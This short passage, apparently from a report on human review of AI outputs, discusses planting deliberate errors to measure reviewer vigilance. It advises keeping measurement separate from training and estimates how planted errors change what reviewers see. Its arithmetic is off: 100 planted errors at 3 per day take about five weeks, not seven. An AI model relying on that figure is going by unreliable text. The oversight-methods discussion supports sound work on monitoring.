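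Epping and colleagues recommend keeping measurement separate from training. Errors planted for training can be common, but those planted for measurement should be about as rare as real ones. If an organisation planted one error for every 100 outputs, a reviewer who checks 300 outputs a day would see 100 planted errors in about seven weeks. If the real error rate is 1%, even this would double the rate of errors the reviewer sees, and might make them look slightly more careful than they would be without the test.
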